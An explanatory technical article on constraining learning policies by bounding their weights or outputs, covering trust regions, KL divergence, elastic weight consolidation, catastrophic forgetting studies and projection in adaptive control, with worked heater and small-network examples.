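# Bounding a learning policy by constraining its weights or its behaviour

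## Where a bound on a learning policy can be placed

A policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In machine learning, the rule is usually a trained model whose weights or parameters, a list of adjustable numbers written θ, determine what it does. A robot arm runs on such a policy, and so does a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Many policies keep changing after testing. A robot may adapt to a heavier load, or a company may train its language model further on new data. Each round of learning changes the weights, so the earlier test results apply to a different policy. Bounding a learning policy means limiting what these later changes can do.

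### A controller with one weight

A room heater is about the smallest useful example. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a teaching page, describes a proportional controller, which sets the heater's power in proportion to the gap between the target temperature and the measured one:

power = θ × (target − temperature)

The observation is the gap and the action is the power. A single weight θ, which engineers call the gain, determines the policy. The power is never below zero, because a heater cannot cool a room, and it never exceeds some maximum.

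Some invented numbers make the example concrete. Measure temperature in degrees above the outdoor air, set the target at 20, and suppose that every minute the room keeps nine tenths of its warmth and gains a tenth of a degree per unit of power:

next temperature = 0.9 × temperature + 0.1 × power

With a gain of θ, this room settles 20/(1 + θ) degrees below the target. A gain of 4 leaves it 4 degrees too cold, and a gain of 9 leaves it 2 degrees too cold. The shortfall never reaches zero, because the heat stays on only while the room is below the target. A learning rule designed to shrink the shortfall will therefore keep raising the gain, and each change to θ is an update.

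Too high a gain makes the room's temperature oscillate. The distance between the temperature and its settling point changes by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1θ each minute, where θ is the gain. At a gain of 9 the factor is zero, and the room settles after one minute. At 15 it is −0.6, so the temperature overshoots and the swings die away. Above 19 the factor passes −1, and each swing is larger than the last until the heater hits its limits.

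The value 20 causes trouble only in the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together, each affecting the other's next input. Åström and Murray warn in their textbook on feedback systems that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here, so an engineer has to analyse the system as a whole. Feedback can steady a system, but it can also produce oscillation or runaway that neither part would show alone. The same weight can also behave well in one environment and badly in another. In a smaller room that warms by 0.2 degrees per unit of power, the swings start to grow at a gain of 9.5, so a gain of 12 is stable in the large room but unstable in the small one.

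### Four places for a limit

Suppose an engineer wants the gain to keep learning in the large room but never to come near 19.

The engineer can limit the weight itself, for example by permitting only gains from 0 to 12. That range is the admissible set, the weight values that learning is allowed to reach. If an update would set the gain to 14, projection sets it to 12 instead, the nearest permitted value. The same idea works for a network with many weights. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives each weight its own interval and clips it back into that interval after every learning step.

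A limit can also apply to each update. If the gain may move by at most half a unit a night, learning slows down and people have time to notice trouble. But the rule doesn't limit the total change, so a gain that starts at 9 can still pass 19 on the twenty-first night. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, relies heavily on such limits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) keeps each new policy within a set distance of the previous one, in an area called the trust region. A simpler successor, Proximal Policy Optimization, computes the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action and cuts off the learning signal once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this clipping has become common in training language models.

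The engineer can instead keep the anchor fixed by choosing one trusted policy, the reference policy, and measuring every later policy against it. This usually means comparing outputs rather than weights, so the result depends on the inputs. Suppose the reference policy has a gain of 9 and the new policy has a gain of 12. When the room is 2 degrees too cold, they output 18 and 24 units of power. When it is half a degree too cold, they output 4.5 and 6. Checking only small temperature gaps would therefore make the policies seem closer than they are.

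The last place to put a bound is on the policy's output at run time. A safety filter, a component outside the policy, checks each action and blocks or changes it before it takes effect. For example, it might cap the power at 30 units or cut the heat once the room passes 22 degrees. These limits hold whatever value θ has reached, but they do not constrain θ itself. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, point out that such methods leave the policy's weights uncertified, and Anisimov and colleagues add that a filter may hide the loss of safe behaviour rather than prevent it. If someone later removes the filter, the policy runs unchecked with whatever behaviour it has learned.

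Cao and colleagues sort existing work into output-level safety (filters), training-time safety (trust regions, constrained gradients and projections, including their own weight-space method) and data-level safety. Data-level methods remove unsafe examples or steer sampling towards safe ones. They influence what the policy learns but don't limit what it can become, so they aren't bounds in the sense used here. Anisimov and colleagues sort methods by the space in which they enforce the constraint, including weights, actions, probability ratios and the state of the environment. People often care most about limits on the state, such as "the room never passes 24 degrees". A learner can't impose such a limit directly, because it has to act through the heater, and that requires some knowledge of the room.

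### Measuring the distance between two policies

The heater's policy outputs one number, so subtracting one version's output from another's is enough to compare them. Many policies output probabilities, and the literature mostly uses two measures to compare those.

For example, a policy might have two actions, "heat" and "off", in a room that is already warm. The reference policy heats with probability 0.01, and after some learning, the new policy heats with probability 0.05.

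Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Here it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, with the expectation taken under the new policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

KL(new ‖ reference) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.080 − 0.039 = 0.041 nats

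The KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Swapping the policies changes the result to about 0.025 nats. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses the swapped order and averages under the old policy.

Total variation is the easier of the two to read. A cap of 0.04 means that no event, however bad, can become more than four percentage points likelier at that input. KL divergence reacts far more strongly to actions that the reference policy avoids. Had the reference policy never heated a warm room, any positive probability of heating would make the divergence infinite, while the total variation distance would be a modest 0.05. Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses to analyse trust regions, connects the two:

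total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL limit of 0.02 nats therefore keeps total variation at or below 0.1 and the chance of heating at or below 0.11. A probability of 0.11 may be acceptable for an action that wastes a minute of heat, but intolerable for one that opens a gas valve.

The discussion so far concerns a single input, but a policy receives many. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* starts with a limit on the largest divergence at any state, then replaces it for practical use with a limit on the average over states. The average can be 0.01 nats even if the policy diverges by 1 nat at one state in a hundred and does not change at the others.

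### Hard and soft, each step and in total

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021). A hard constraint holds at every time step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability, and is equivalent to a hard constraint when that probability is 1. A soft constraint only encourages compliance, typically by adding a penalty to the quantity the learner minimises.

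The heater shows what can go wrong with a penalty. Let the learner minimise

c × 20/(1 + θ) + λ(θ − 9)²

where c is the price of each degree of shortfall and λ sets the cost of moving away from a trusted gain of 9. If c is more than 400 times λ, the minimum lies above 19, in the unstable range. The shortfall formula goes on improving there even though the room no longer settles at all. A hard limit of 12 would have held at any price. Anisimov and colleagues raise this same objection to elastic weight consolidation, a method from continual learning (the study of models that learn one task after another) which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks: a strong enough reward simply outweighs the penalty.

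Hard constraints sometimes fail because no available action satisfies all of them, or because the permitted actions leave the system stuck. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists these two problems, feasibility and deadlock, among the open problems of hard run-time filters. Practical systems often mix the levels, and Brunke and colleagues describe the typical pattern as hard limits on the machine's inputs and softer ones on its resulting state. For example, a heater can always stay under a power cap, but it can't guarantee a cool room in a heatwave. The word "hard" therefore means little unless we know what is being constrained, since a hard limit on θ may not limit temperature at all.

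Constraints can also be per-step, applying at each moment, or cumulative, applying to a total. In reinforcement learning, that total is often the expected total over a whole run. A rule that allows an average of 30 degree-minutes of overheating a day would be satisfied by 99 days with no overheating and one day with 3,000 degree-minutes. Cao and colleagues make this criticism of much of the constrained-learning literature, which controls expected cost but typically does not ensure that each run stays safe during training.

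A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. A model can therefore stay within a small limit at each token and still drift far over a page. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a budget on accumulated divergence, with tighter limits near the beginning, because an early deviation affects all the text that follows.

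### From permitted weights to acceptable outcomes

A bound on the weights is easy to enforce and, unlike a filter, becomes part of the policy. But people care about behaviour, so they need an argument that the bound on the weights keeps behaviour acceptable. That argument requires a specification, which is a checkable statement of what counts as acceptable behaviour, together with the inputs on which it must hold. Given a specification, the argument has four premises.

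1. The weights stay in the admissible set.
2. Every weight vector in the set meets the specification on the stated inputs.
3. The inputs that the policy meets in use are among the stated ones.
4. Meeting the specification at each step gives acceptable outcomes over time, even while the weights change.

Projection alone establishes only premise 1. It returns the nearest point in whatever set it is given. If an engineer typed 120 instead of 12, the projection would be just as exact, but the set would contain many unstable gains.

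Suppose the heater's specification is that power never exceeds 40 units when the room is at most 3 degrees too cold. Premise 2 is then easy to prove, because the largest permitted gain is 12 and power is therefore at most 12 × 3 = 36 units. For a neural network, one multiplication isn't enough, and someone has to prove the property for every combination of permitted weights at once.

Premise 3 fails if someone opens a window and the room becomes 5 degrees too cold. A gain of 12 then produces an output of 60 units. The weight is still in its set, and strictly speaking the specification is not violated, because it does not cover that input.

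Premise 4 can fail while the other three hold. This happens when the controller, with its gain of 12, is moved to the small room. Once the temperature there is between 18 and 21 degrees, it stays in that range, so the room is never more than 2 degrees too cold and the power never exceeds 24 units. Every action meets the specification, but from almost any starting point the temperature never settles. An engineer could specify limits on the temperature instead of the power, but proving premise 2 would then require a model of the room.

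Changing the weights adds a further difficulty. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) warn in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* that replacing one stabilising policy with another can destabilise the closed loop, even when each would be stable if left in place. A system with one temperature and one gain is too simple to show this, but two quantities, x and y, are enough. Under policy A, the next x is twice the current y and the next y is zero. Under policy B, the next y is twice the current x and the next x is zero. Either policy, left alone, brings both quantities to zero within two steps. But if the system starts at x = 0, y = 1 and the policies alternate, beginning with A, the nonzero quantity goes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Both policies could belong to an admissible set in which every member had passed its test. Saccani and colleagues therefore restrict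 when a controller can be replaced. A new one takes over only when the system is close enough to rest, and the system must be closer to rest if the new controller reacts more strongly.

Sometimes the assumptions can close these gaps. Anisimov and colleagues work with a finite set of states, so they can list every state in which some action is dangerous, which satisfies premise 3. They label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. They also require that each listed state offer at least one safe action, and they have the policy always take its most probable action. Under these assumptions, a policy that is safe at each step is safe over the whole run, even if its weights change during the run. The guarantee covers only the original task, for which the labels exist, and not the new task the policy is learning.

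## Distance between weights and distance between behaviours

Raising the heater's gain from 9 to 10 raises its power by a ninth whenever the room is too cold, so a range of permitted gains is also a range of permitted responses. In a neural network, a large change to the weights can leave every output the same, while a tiny change can double them all. This makes it hard to bound a network's behaviour by defining the admissible set as a ball or box around some trusted weights.

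### Distant weights, identical outputs

A network with two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w2 · max(0, w1·x)

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When w1 is positive, the network outputs w1·w2·x for a positive x and zero for a negative one, so only the product of the weights matters. The network returns x for every positive input at both (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), although these two settings are about 99 units apart.

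Adding 0.01 to w2 raises the product from 1 to 2 and doubles every positive output. Subtracting 0.01 instead makes the network return zero for every input. At (1, 1), the same step would have changed the outputs by one per cent.

Multiplying w1 by any positive number and dividing w2 by the same number does not change this function. This property, called rescaling symmetry, holds at every hidden unit of a larger ReLU network. It makes a fixed radius hard to interpret. A radius of 1 around (1, 1) excludes (100, 0.01), which computes the same function, while a radius of 0.01 around (100, 0.01) includes weights that double the output and weights that reduce it to zero. An engineer could remove this ambiguity by requiring the two weights to be equal in size, but deep networks have a worse problem, as the next calculation shows.

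### A worst-case bound, and why depth inflates it

A small weight change does guarantee a small output change when the following inequality holds across the admissible set:

|f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)| ≤ L · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between two weight settings, and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the maximum rate at which the output can change per unit of that distance. In the two-weight network, the maximum rate at weights (w1, w2) is |x|·√(w1² + w2²) for positive x, which is about 1.4x at (1, 1) and 100x at (100, 0.01). If the weights must stay within a distance R of zero, L = R·|x| works everywhere in the set. A finite L requires some such limit on the weights, and a single L for all inputs also requires a limit on |x|.

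Depth makes L grow because each layer multiplies what it receives. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, write the difference between two networks one layer at a time:

Δs = ΔW · a₀ + W₁ · Δa + Δb

Δs is the difference at the current layer before its ReLU. The first term comes from the change in this layer's weights, ΔW, acting on the old input a₀. The last term comes from the change in the layer's constant offset, b. In the middle term, the new weights W₁ multiply the difference Δa from the layer below. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, but W₁ can, and this repeats at every layer above. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, one that arises in the first layer can be up to 2⁹ = 512 times larger at the output. With twenty layers, the factor is 524,288.

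The growth doesn't depend on large weights. In a chain of ten weights that all equal 1, adding 0.1 to each multiplies the output by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. In a chain of fifty, the factor is about 117.

The bound is valid, but in a deep network it is often too loose to use. With L at 524,288, guaranteeing that no output moves by more than 0.1 would mean moving the weights a distance of at most about 0.0000002, and the network would learn nothing. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on how far the outputs move, so a large weight change may not alter them at all.

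*Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) measured how far ordinary training is from the worst case, using a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It tracked the straight-line distance between weights and the average distance between outputs on the same images. A given weight movement changed the outputs more early in training than later, and the ratio of output change to weight movement levelled off around the time the test error did. Measured from the starting point, the two distances rose together. But from one pass through the data to the next, they were negatively correlated for most of training, meaning that passes with more weight movement tended to change the outputs less.

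They also trained three copies from different random starting weights. The copies' weights began far apart and moved further apart, yet their outputs followed almost the same path at first. These results come from small networks from 2018, so they don't establish the ratio of output distance to weight distance in a modern language model, but they do show that the ratio can change within a single training run. A practical finding that remains useful is that a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few per cent, so measuring behaviour directly takes little computation.

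### The Fisher matrix as a local exchange rate

For a policy that outputs probabilities, calculus gives a better conversion, provided the step is small. Call the change in the weights Δ. The KL divergence between the old policy and the new one is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so Δ = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero. The first term left in the Taylor expansion is the curvature:

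KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column per weight. The entry for weights i and j is the product of the slopes of an action's log-probability with respect to each weight, averaged over the inputs and over the actions the old policy would choose. A weight that strongly affects the probabilities has a large entry on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of two weights reinforce or cancel each other. Both orders of the KL divergence lead to the same formula.

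The two-weight network can be used to test the Fisher estimate of KL divergence. Let its output be the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, from which the policy draws its action. The KL divergence at any input is then half the squared difference between the two outputs. At x = 1, with w1 positive, the Fisher matrix F has w2² and w1² on its diagonal and w1·w2 in the other two places. For a step that adds 0.01 to w2 at (100, 0.01), the estimate is ½ × 100² × 0.01² = 0.5 nats, which is exact because the output goes from 1 to 2. For the same step at (1, 1), it is 0.00005 nats. The Fisher matrix accounts for the scale of the weights, while the plain distance is 0.01 in both cases.

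The formula is unreliable over long distances. For the move from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), it gives about 4,800 nats, when the true divergence is zero. An overestimate only makes a limit too strict, but an underestimate is worse because it can let the behaviour change by more than the limit. At (−1, 1), with x = 1, the ReLU is off and the output is zero. Small changes to either weight don't affect the output, so every entry of F is zero and the formula gives zero divergence for a step of any size. Yet moving w1 from −1 to 1 turns the ReLU on and raises the output from 0 to 1, a true divergence of 0.5 nats.

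Dhawan and colleagues found that the approximation also falls short in real training. They report that even with the exact curvature, networks that learn a sequence of tasks can do poorly on average accuracy and on keeping earlier skills. They attribute this to the formula itself, which in effect treats the network as linear in its weights. Their replacement linearises only the ReLUs, so it still captures how weights in different layers multiply one another.

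### Elastic weight consolidation

The formula's main use in continual learning has been to counter catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during later training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 then surprised researchers by showing drastic forgetting after only a little new training. Lack of capacity need not be the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on inputs the learner no longer trains on, so it is a fair test of any limit meant to preserve behaviour.

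Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows from the Fisher formula in three steps. Suppose a network has learned task A, reaching weights θ_A, and now has to learn task B. Ideally it would minimise its loss on B plus a cost for changing its behaviour on A:

loss on B + λ · KL(old policy ‖ new policy), averaged over A's inputs

The learner may no longer have A's inputs, so replace the KL term with its approximation, ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F computed on A before the data go away. For a network with a million weights, though, F has a trillion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal:

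loss on B + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

The penalty now pulls each weight back toward its old value with a force equal to F_i times the distance the weight has moved. Anisimov and colleagues use this soft penalty as a baseline for their hard constraint.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries can make the formula overstate the effect of a weight change. In the two-weight network, raising w1 from 1 to 1.1 and lowering w2 from 1 to 1/1.1 (about 0.909) keeps their product at 1, so no output changes. The full Fisher formula gives a penalty of 0.00004 nats, because the off-diagonal entries let the two changes nearly cancel. The diagonal version gives 0.009 nats, about 220 times as much. EWC therefore discourages some weight changes that don't affect behaviour. Like the full formula, it also fails to account for units that are switched off.

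Implementations often take another shortcut by using the labels in the training data instead of the actions the old policy would choose. Dhawan and colleagues caution that the resulting "empirical" Fisher matrix has weaker theoretical support and can behave differently.

### Holding the outputs fixed

The alternative is to skip the conversion and penalise changes in the outputs directly. This is functional regularization, and it needs inputs on which to compare the old and new networks. Li and Hoiem's learning without forgetting, from 2017, uses inputs from the new task. It records the old network's outputs on these inputs before training starts, then penalises the new network for deviating from them. Other methods store a sample of old inputs. The simplest form of replay also stores old examples, but trains on their correct answers again rather than on the old network's outputs.

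Benjamin and colleagues compared several of these on eight versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Their method stored 1,024 old examples with the network's original predictions for them, and penalised departures from those predictions. By the eighth task, a network with no protection had forgotten the first almost entirely. The output penalty preserved more than either EWC or retraining on the same 1,024 examples. It did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, another weight penalty, which penalises changes to each weight according to how much that weight contributed to reducing the loss during training. On this evidence, the choice between constraining weights and constraining outputs mattered less than how well a method judged which weights were important.

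The two approaches also differ in how much memory they need. EWC stores an old value and a stiffness for every weight, which for a small digit classifier with two layers of 400 units takes as much space as 1,465 of the images. Storing a few hundred inputs takes less memory, if the law and the data's owner allow it.

Language models can avoid that condition because they can generate their old inputs themselves. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a two-million-parameter model on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, the model completely forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It stopped forgetting them when it first generated examples of the earlier tasks and then trained on those alongside the new task.

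They got a similar result when teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public model, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in general-knowledge test scores, whether they computed it on text the model had generated or on public training data from a different model. Ordinary next-word training on that public data caused more forgetting than using no replay. They suggest this is probably because next-word training pushes the model to learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes to the model's predictions on it.

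But an output penalty can't add capacity to the network. Marek and colleagues also trained a six-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, far more than is usual for its size, until it had little spare capacity. Teaching it more Spanish then made its English worse, and a stronger penalty preserved more English only by limiting how much Spanish it learned. Larger models, or models with less training, could learn the new material and keep the old.

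### Does forgetting follow KL divergence or weight change?

The most direct comparison of the two distances is in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The paper first compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has produced itself. A language model with three billion parameters reached similar scores on mathematics, science questions and tool use with either method, but lost far more of its other abilities under supervised fine-tuning. A robot policy learning to pick up a can showed the same gap.

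To find out what caused the forgetting, they built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, asking only whether each digit was odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. Varying the learning rate and schedule gave roughly 500 runs per training method, counting intermediate checkpoints. For each run, they recorded how much accuracy on clothing had fallen and how far the network had moved by various measures.

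The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged under the old policy | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged under the new policy | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
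| Change in hidden activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In some runs the weights moved a long way without forgetting, while in others forgetting followed a small move. The Fisher-weighted row is especially informative because it is close to the quantity that EWC penalises. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, but measured the KL divergence only on the new one. Although the old-task inputs are more relevant to forgetting, the Fisher-weighted distance predicted it much less well than the KL divergence did.

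For each digit, they then worked out which fully correct label probabilities were closest in KL divergence to the original network's, and ran supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from those probabilities. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended on how far the final policy was from the original, and reinforcement learning had tended to end up close to it.

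The evidence is weaker for larger models. In the language-model runs, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71, and the detailed comparison with weight measures covers only the small network. The authors also say they have no mechanism to explain why divergence on the new task disrupts old skills, and that they don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

### Replies from 2026

Later work has mostly agreed that raw weight change is a poor guide to forgetting. *Geometry Conflict* (2026) tracked language models through successive rounds of training and found that larger weight updates went with slightly less forgetting (correlation −0.28, rank correlation −0.48). Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, looked for a sign that a run was about to forget badly. They tried three norms of the weight change, in absolute and relative form, but none separated the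 runs that forgot from those that didn't.

The evidence for the KL half of the claim is more mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models of seven and eight billion parameters. After training on invented news stories, forgetting rose with KL divergence, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the five per cent level. These results don't confirm the pattern in larger models, but they are too few to overturn it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found the expected direction in models trained first for safety and then on school mathematics.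 Their safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as KL divergence from the earlier model grew.

Joshi and colleagues mainly objected to the idea that learning on-policy is what prevents forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) had based a training method on that idea in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In their method, a copy of the model sees a worked example and teaches the model, which practises on its own answers. They reported much less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues reran the comparison and found that much of the gap came from the training settings. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered supervised fine-tuning's score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but raised its score on the old tasks by 9.27 points.

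Tuning both methods for old and new tasks together nearly closed the gap on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation kept a clear lead: it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it might seem. The small-network experiment had already shown that supervised fine-tuning can forget very little, given the right labels. Joshi and colleagues did not report KL divergence as one of their warning signs, so we can't tell from their runs whether the gentler settings worked by keeping it low. Their runs do give reason to doubt any ranking of methods based on a single learning rate.

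### An output penalty protects the inputs it covers

Even if forgetting tracks KL divergence on the new task across ordinary training runs, that correlation does not show that penalising the divergence will protect the old behaviour. Suppose the new task for the two-weight network contains only negative inputs. With w1 positive, the network outputs zero on these inputs whatever the value of w2. A KL penalty computed on them therefore stays at zero while w2 goes from 1 to 1,000 and every positive output grows a thousandfold.

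The theorems on forgetting all average over old inputs. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the tightest result. If a network has fully learned the old task and its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, then its loss on the old task rises by the average KL divergence between old and new predictions on that task's inputs. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average of any score between 0 and 1 over a set of prompts can change by at most the average of √(2·KL) over those same prompts.

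Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a version for policies that write one token at a time:

change in expected reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token, measured on old questions and the old policy's own partial answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees that the expected reward changes by at most 0.1. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

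Standard reinforcement learning computes its KL penalty on the current task instead, and experiments suggest that this does little to improve retention. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters with and without the penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same either way, except for the Llama models on an instruction-following task. They attribute the retention they saw to on-policy data.

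Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that handle images and text on five tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts, and found considerable forgetting. On their four-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised average final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. Across three model sizes, it gave no consistent improvement and consistently slowed the learning of new tasks. They argue that divergence on the current task can serve as a proxy for divergence on old tasks only when their inputs are similar.

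That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation in *RL's Razor* was nearly perfect even though digits and clothing look nothing alike. The correlation was plausibly that high because all the runs trained one small network on one task, so whatever disturbed the digit outputs also disturbed the rest. Training on five unrelated tasks in sequence gives the two divergences more chance to differ.

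The remedy from Luo and colleagues again constrains the weights. Starting from the KL divergence on old tasks, they derive the same diagonal Fisher penalty as EWC, but avoid computing the Fisher matrix by assuming that the weights that moved most during a task mattered most to it. The method then penalises later training for moving those weights. On the four-billion-parameter model, this raised final accuracy to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method, and measured KL divergence on the earlier tasks was also much lower. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2% accuracy. A limit on weights can therefore preserve behaviour quite well when it is tied to that behaviour, even though the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

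Replay chooses the inputs more directly, but its protection is also limited. Suppose one in 10,000 of the texts a model generates concerns a particular dangerous subject. A replay set of 1,000 generated texts would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the penalty would not directly constrain what the model learns to say about that subject.

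## Weight projection in adaptive control

Output penalties and replay compare two policies on a fixed list of inputs. A controller has no such list because its actions affect its next input. Adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust their own weights while running, has dealt with this problem since the 1950s. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace much of the early interest to aircraft autopilots. A fast aircraft flies in such varied conditions that one fixed set of gains may suit only a small part of its range. A rule from 1958 moved the weight in whichever direction reduced the error. Engineers soon found that this could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. They turned to proofs of stability, and later to limits on the weights.

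### How an adaptive controller learns

Engineers call the system under control the plant. Suppose the plant has one measured quantity, x, and responds to the controller's action, u, like this:

rate of change of x = a·x + u

The number a is unknown. The engineer wants x to follow a reference model, an imaginary system that responds to a command r in the desired way:

rate of change of x_m = −3·x_m + r

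The controller uses u = θ·x + r. Plant and model would match exactly if θ were −3 − a, a value usually written θ*. The learner doesn't know a, but it can measure the error e = x − x_m and adjust the weight:

rate of change of θ = −γ·x·e

Here γ sets the speed of learning. If x is positive and too high, θ falls and the controller pushes x down harder.

The stability proof adds the squared error to the squared distance between the weight and its ideal value:

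V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

The error changes at the rate −3e + (θ − θ*)x, so the first term of V changes at the rate −3e² + (θ − θ*)x·e. The second term changes at the rate −(θ − θ*)x·e. The parts containing the unknown θ* cancel, so V changes at the rate −3e². V therefore never rises, and neither the error nor the weight can grow without bound. A quantity used to prove stability this way is called a Lyapunov function.

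The proof also shows that the error shrinks to zero when the command is bounded, but it doesn't show that θ reaches θ*. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as the field's usual order of priorities, with stable control first and then accurate learning of the weights.

### Drift under a disturbance

The system described so far doesn't need a limit on θ. But if the plant has a constant disturbance d, V changes at a rate of −3e² + d·e, which is positive whenever e lies between zero and d/3. V can then rise while the error is small, and the weight can grow as V rises.

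An even simpler plant shows how far this can go. Let the goal be to hold x at zero, let the action be u = −g·x with a gain g (so g is −θ), and let x change at the rate u + d. The learning rule becomes

rate of change of g = γ·x²

With d and γ both equal to 1, x settles near 1/g at any gain and never reaches zero, so g never stops rising. It grows roughly as the cube root of 3t, reaching 10 after about 330 seconds and 20 after about 2,700. The heater from the first section had the same problem, because its learner kept raising the gain to remove a shortfall that no gain could remove. This slow rise in the gain is called parameter drift, and it is hard to spot because x keeps getting closer to zero.

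Drift does no harm in this idealised plant because every positive gain is stable. Real sensors and actuators respond with a lag, and engineers often leave the fastest lags out of their equations. Annaswamy and Fradkov date the recognition of this weakness to work by Rohrs and colleagues in 1982, after which researchers proposed several changes to the learning rule. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) pairs these changes with familiar tools for training models. The table applies them to the example above.

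| Change to the learning rule | Counterpart in machine learning | Final gain if d = 1 | Final gain if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient descent | No limit | No limit |
| Leak: g also shrinks by 0.001·g per second | Penalty on squared weights | 10 | 20.8 |
| Dead zone: no learning while x is below 0.1 | Early stopping | 10 | 30 |
| Projection: g may not exceed 12 | Projected gradient descent | 12 | 12 |

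The leak, which control engineers call σ-modification, is a soft constraint that a large enough disturbance outweighs. A dead zone works if the engineer knows how large the disturbance can be. Only projection gives the same limit in both columns.

### The projection operator, step by step

The heater's projection corrected the gain after each update. Adaptive control often uses a smoother version that slows the weight as it nears the limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) uses an outer limit θmax and a slightly smaller inner limit θ′max, which are 16.7 and about 15 in its example.

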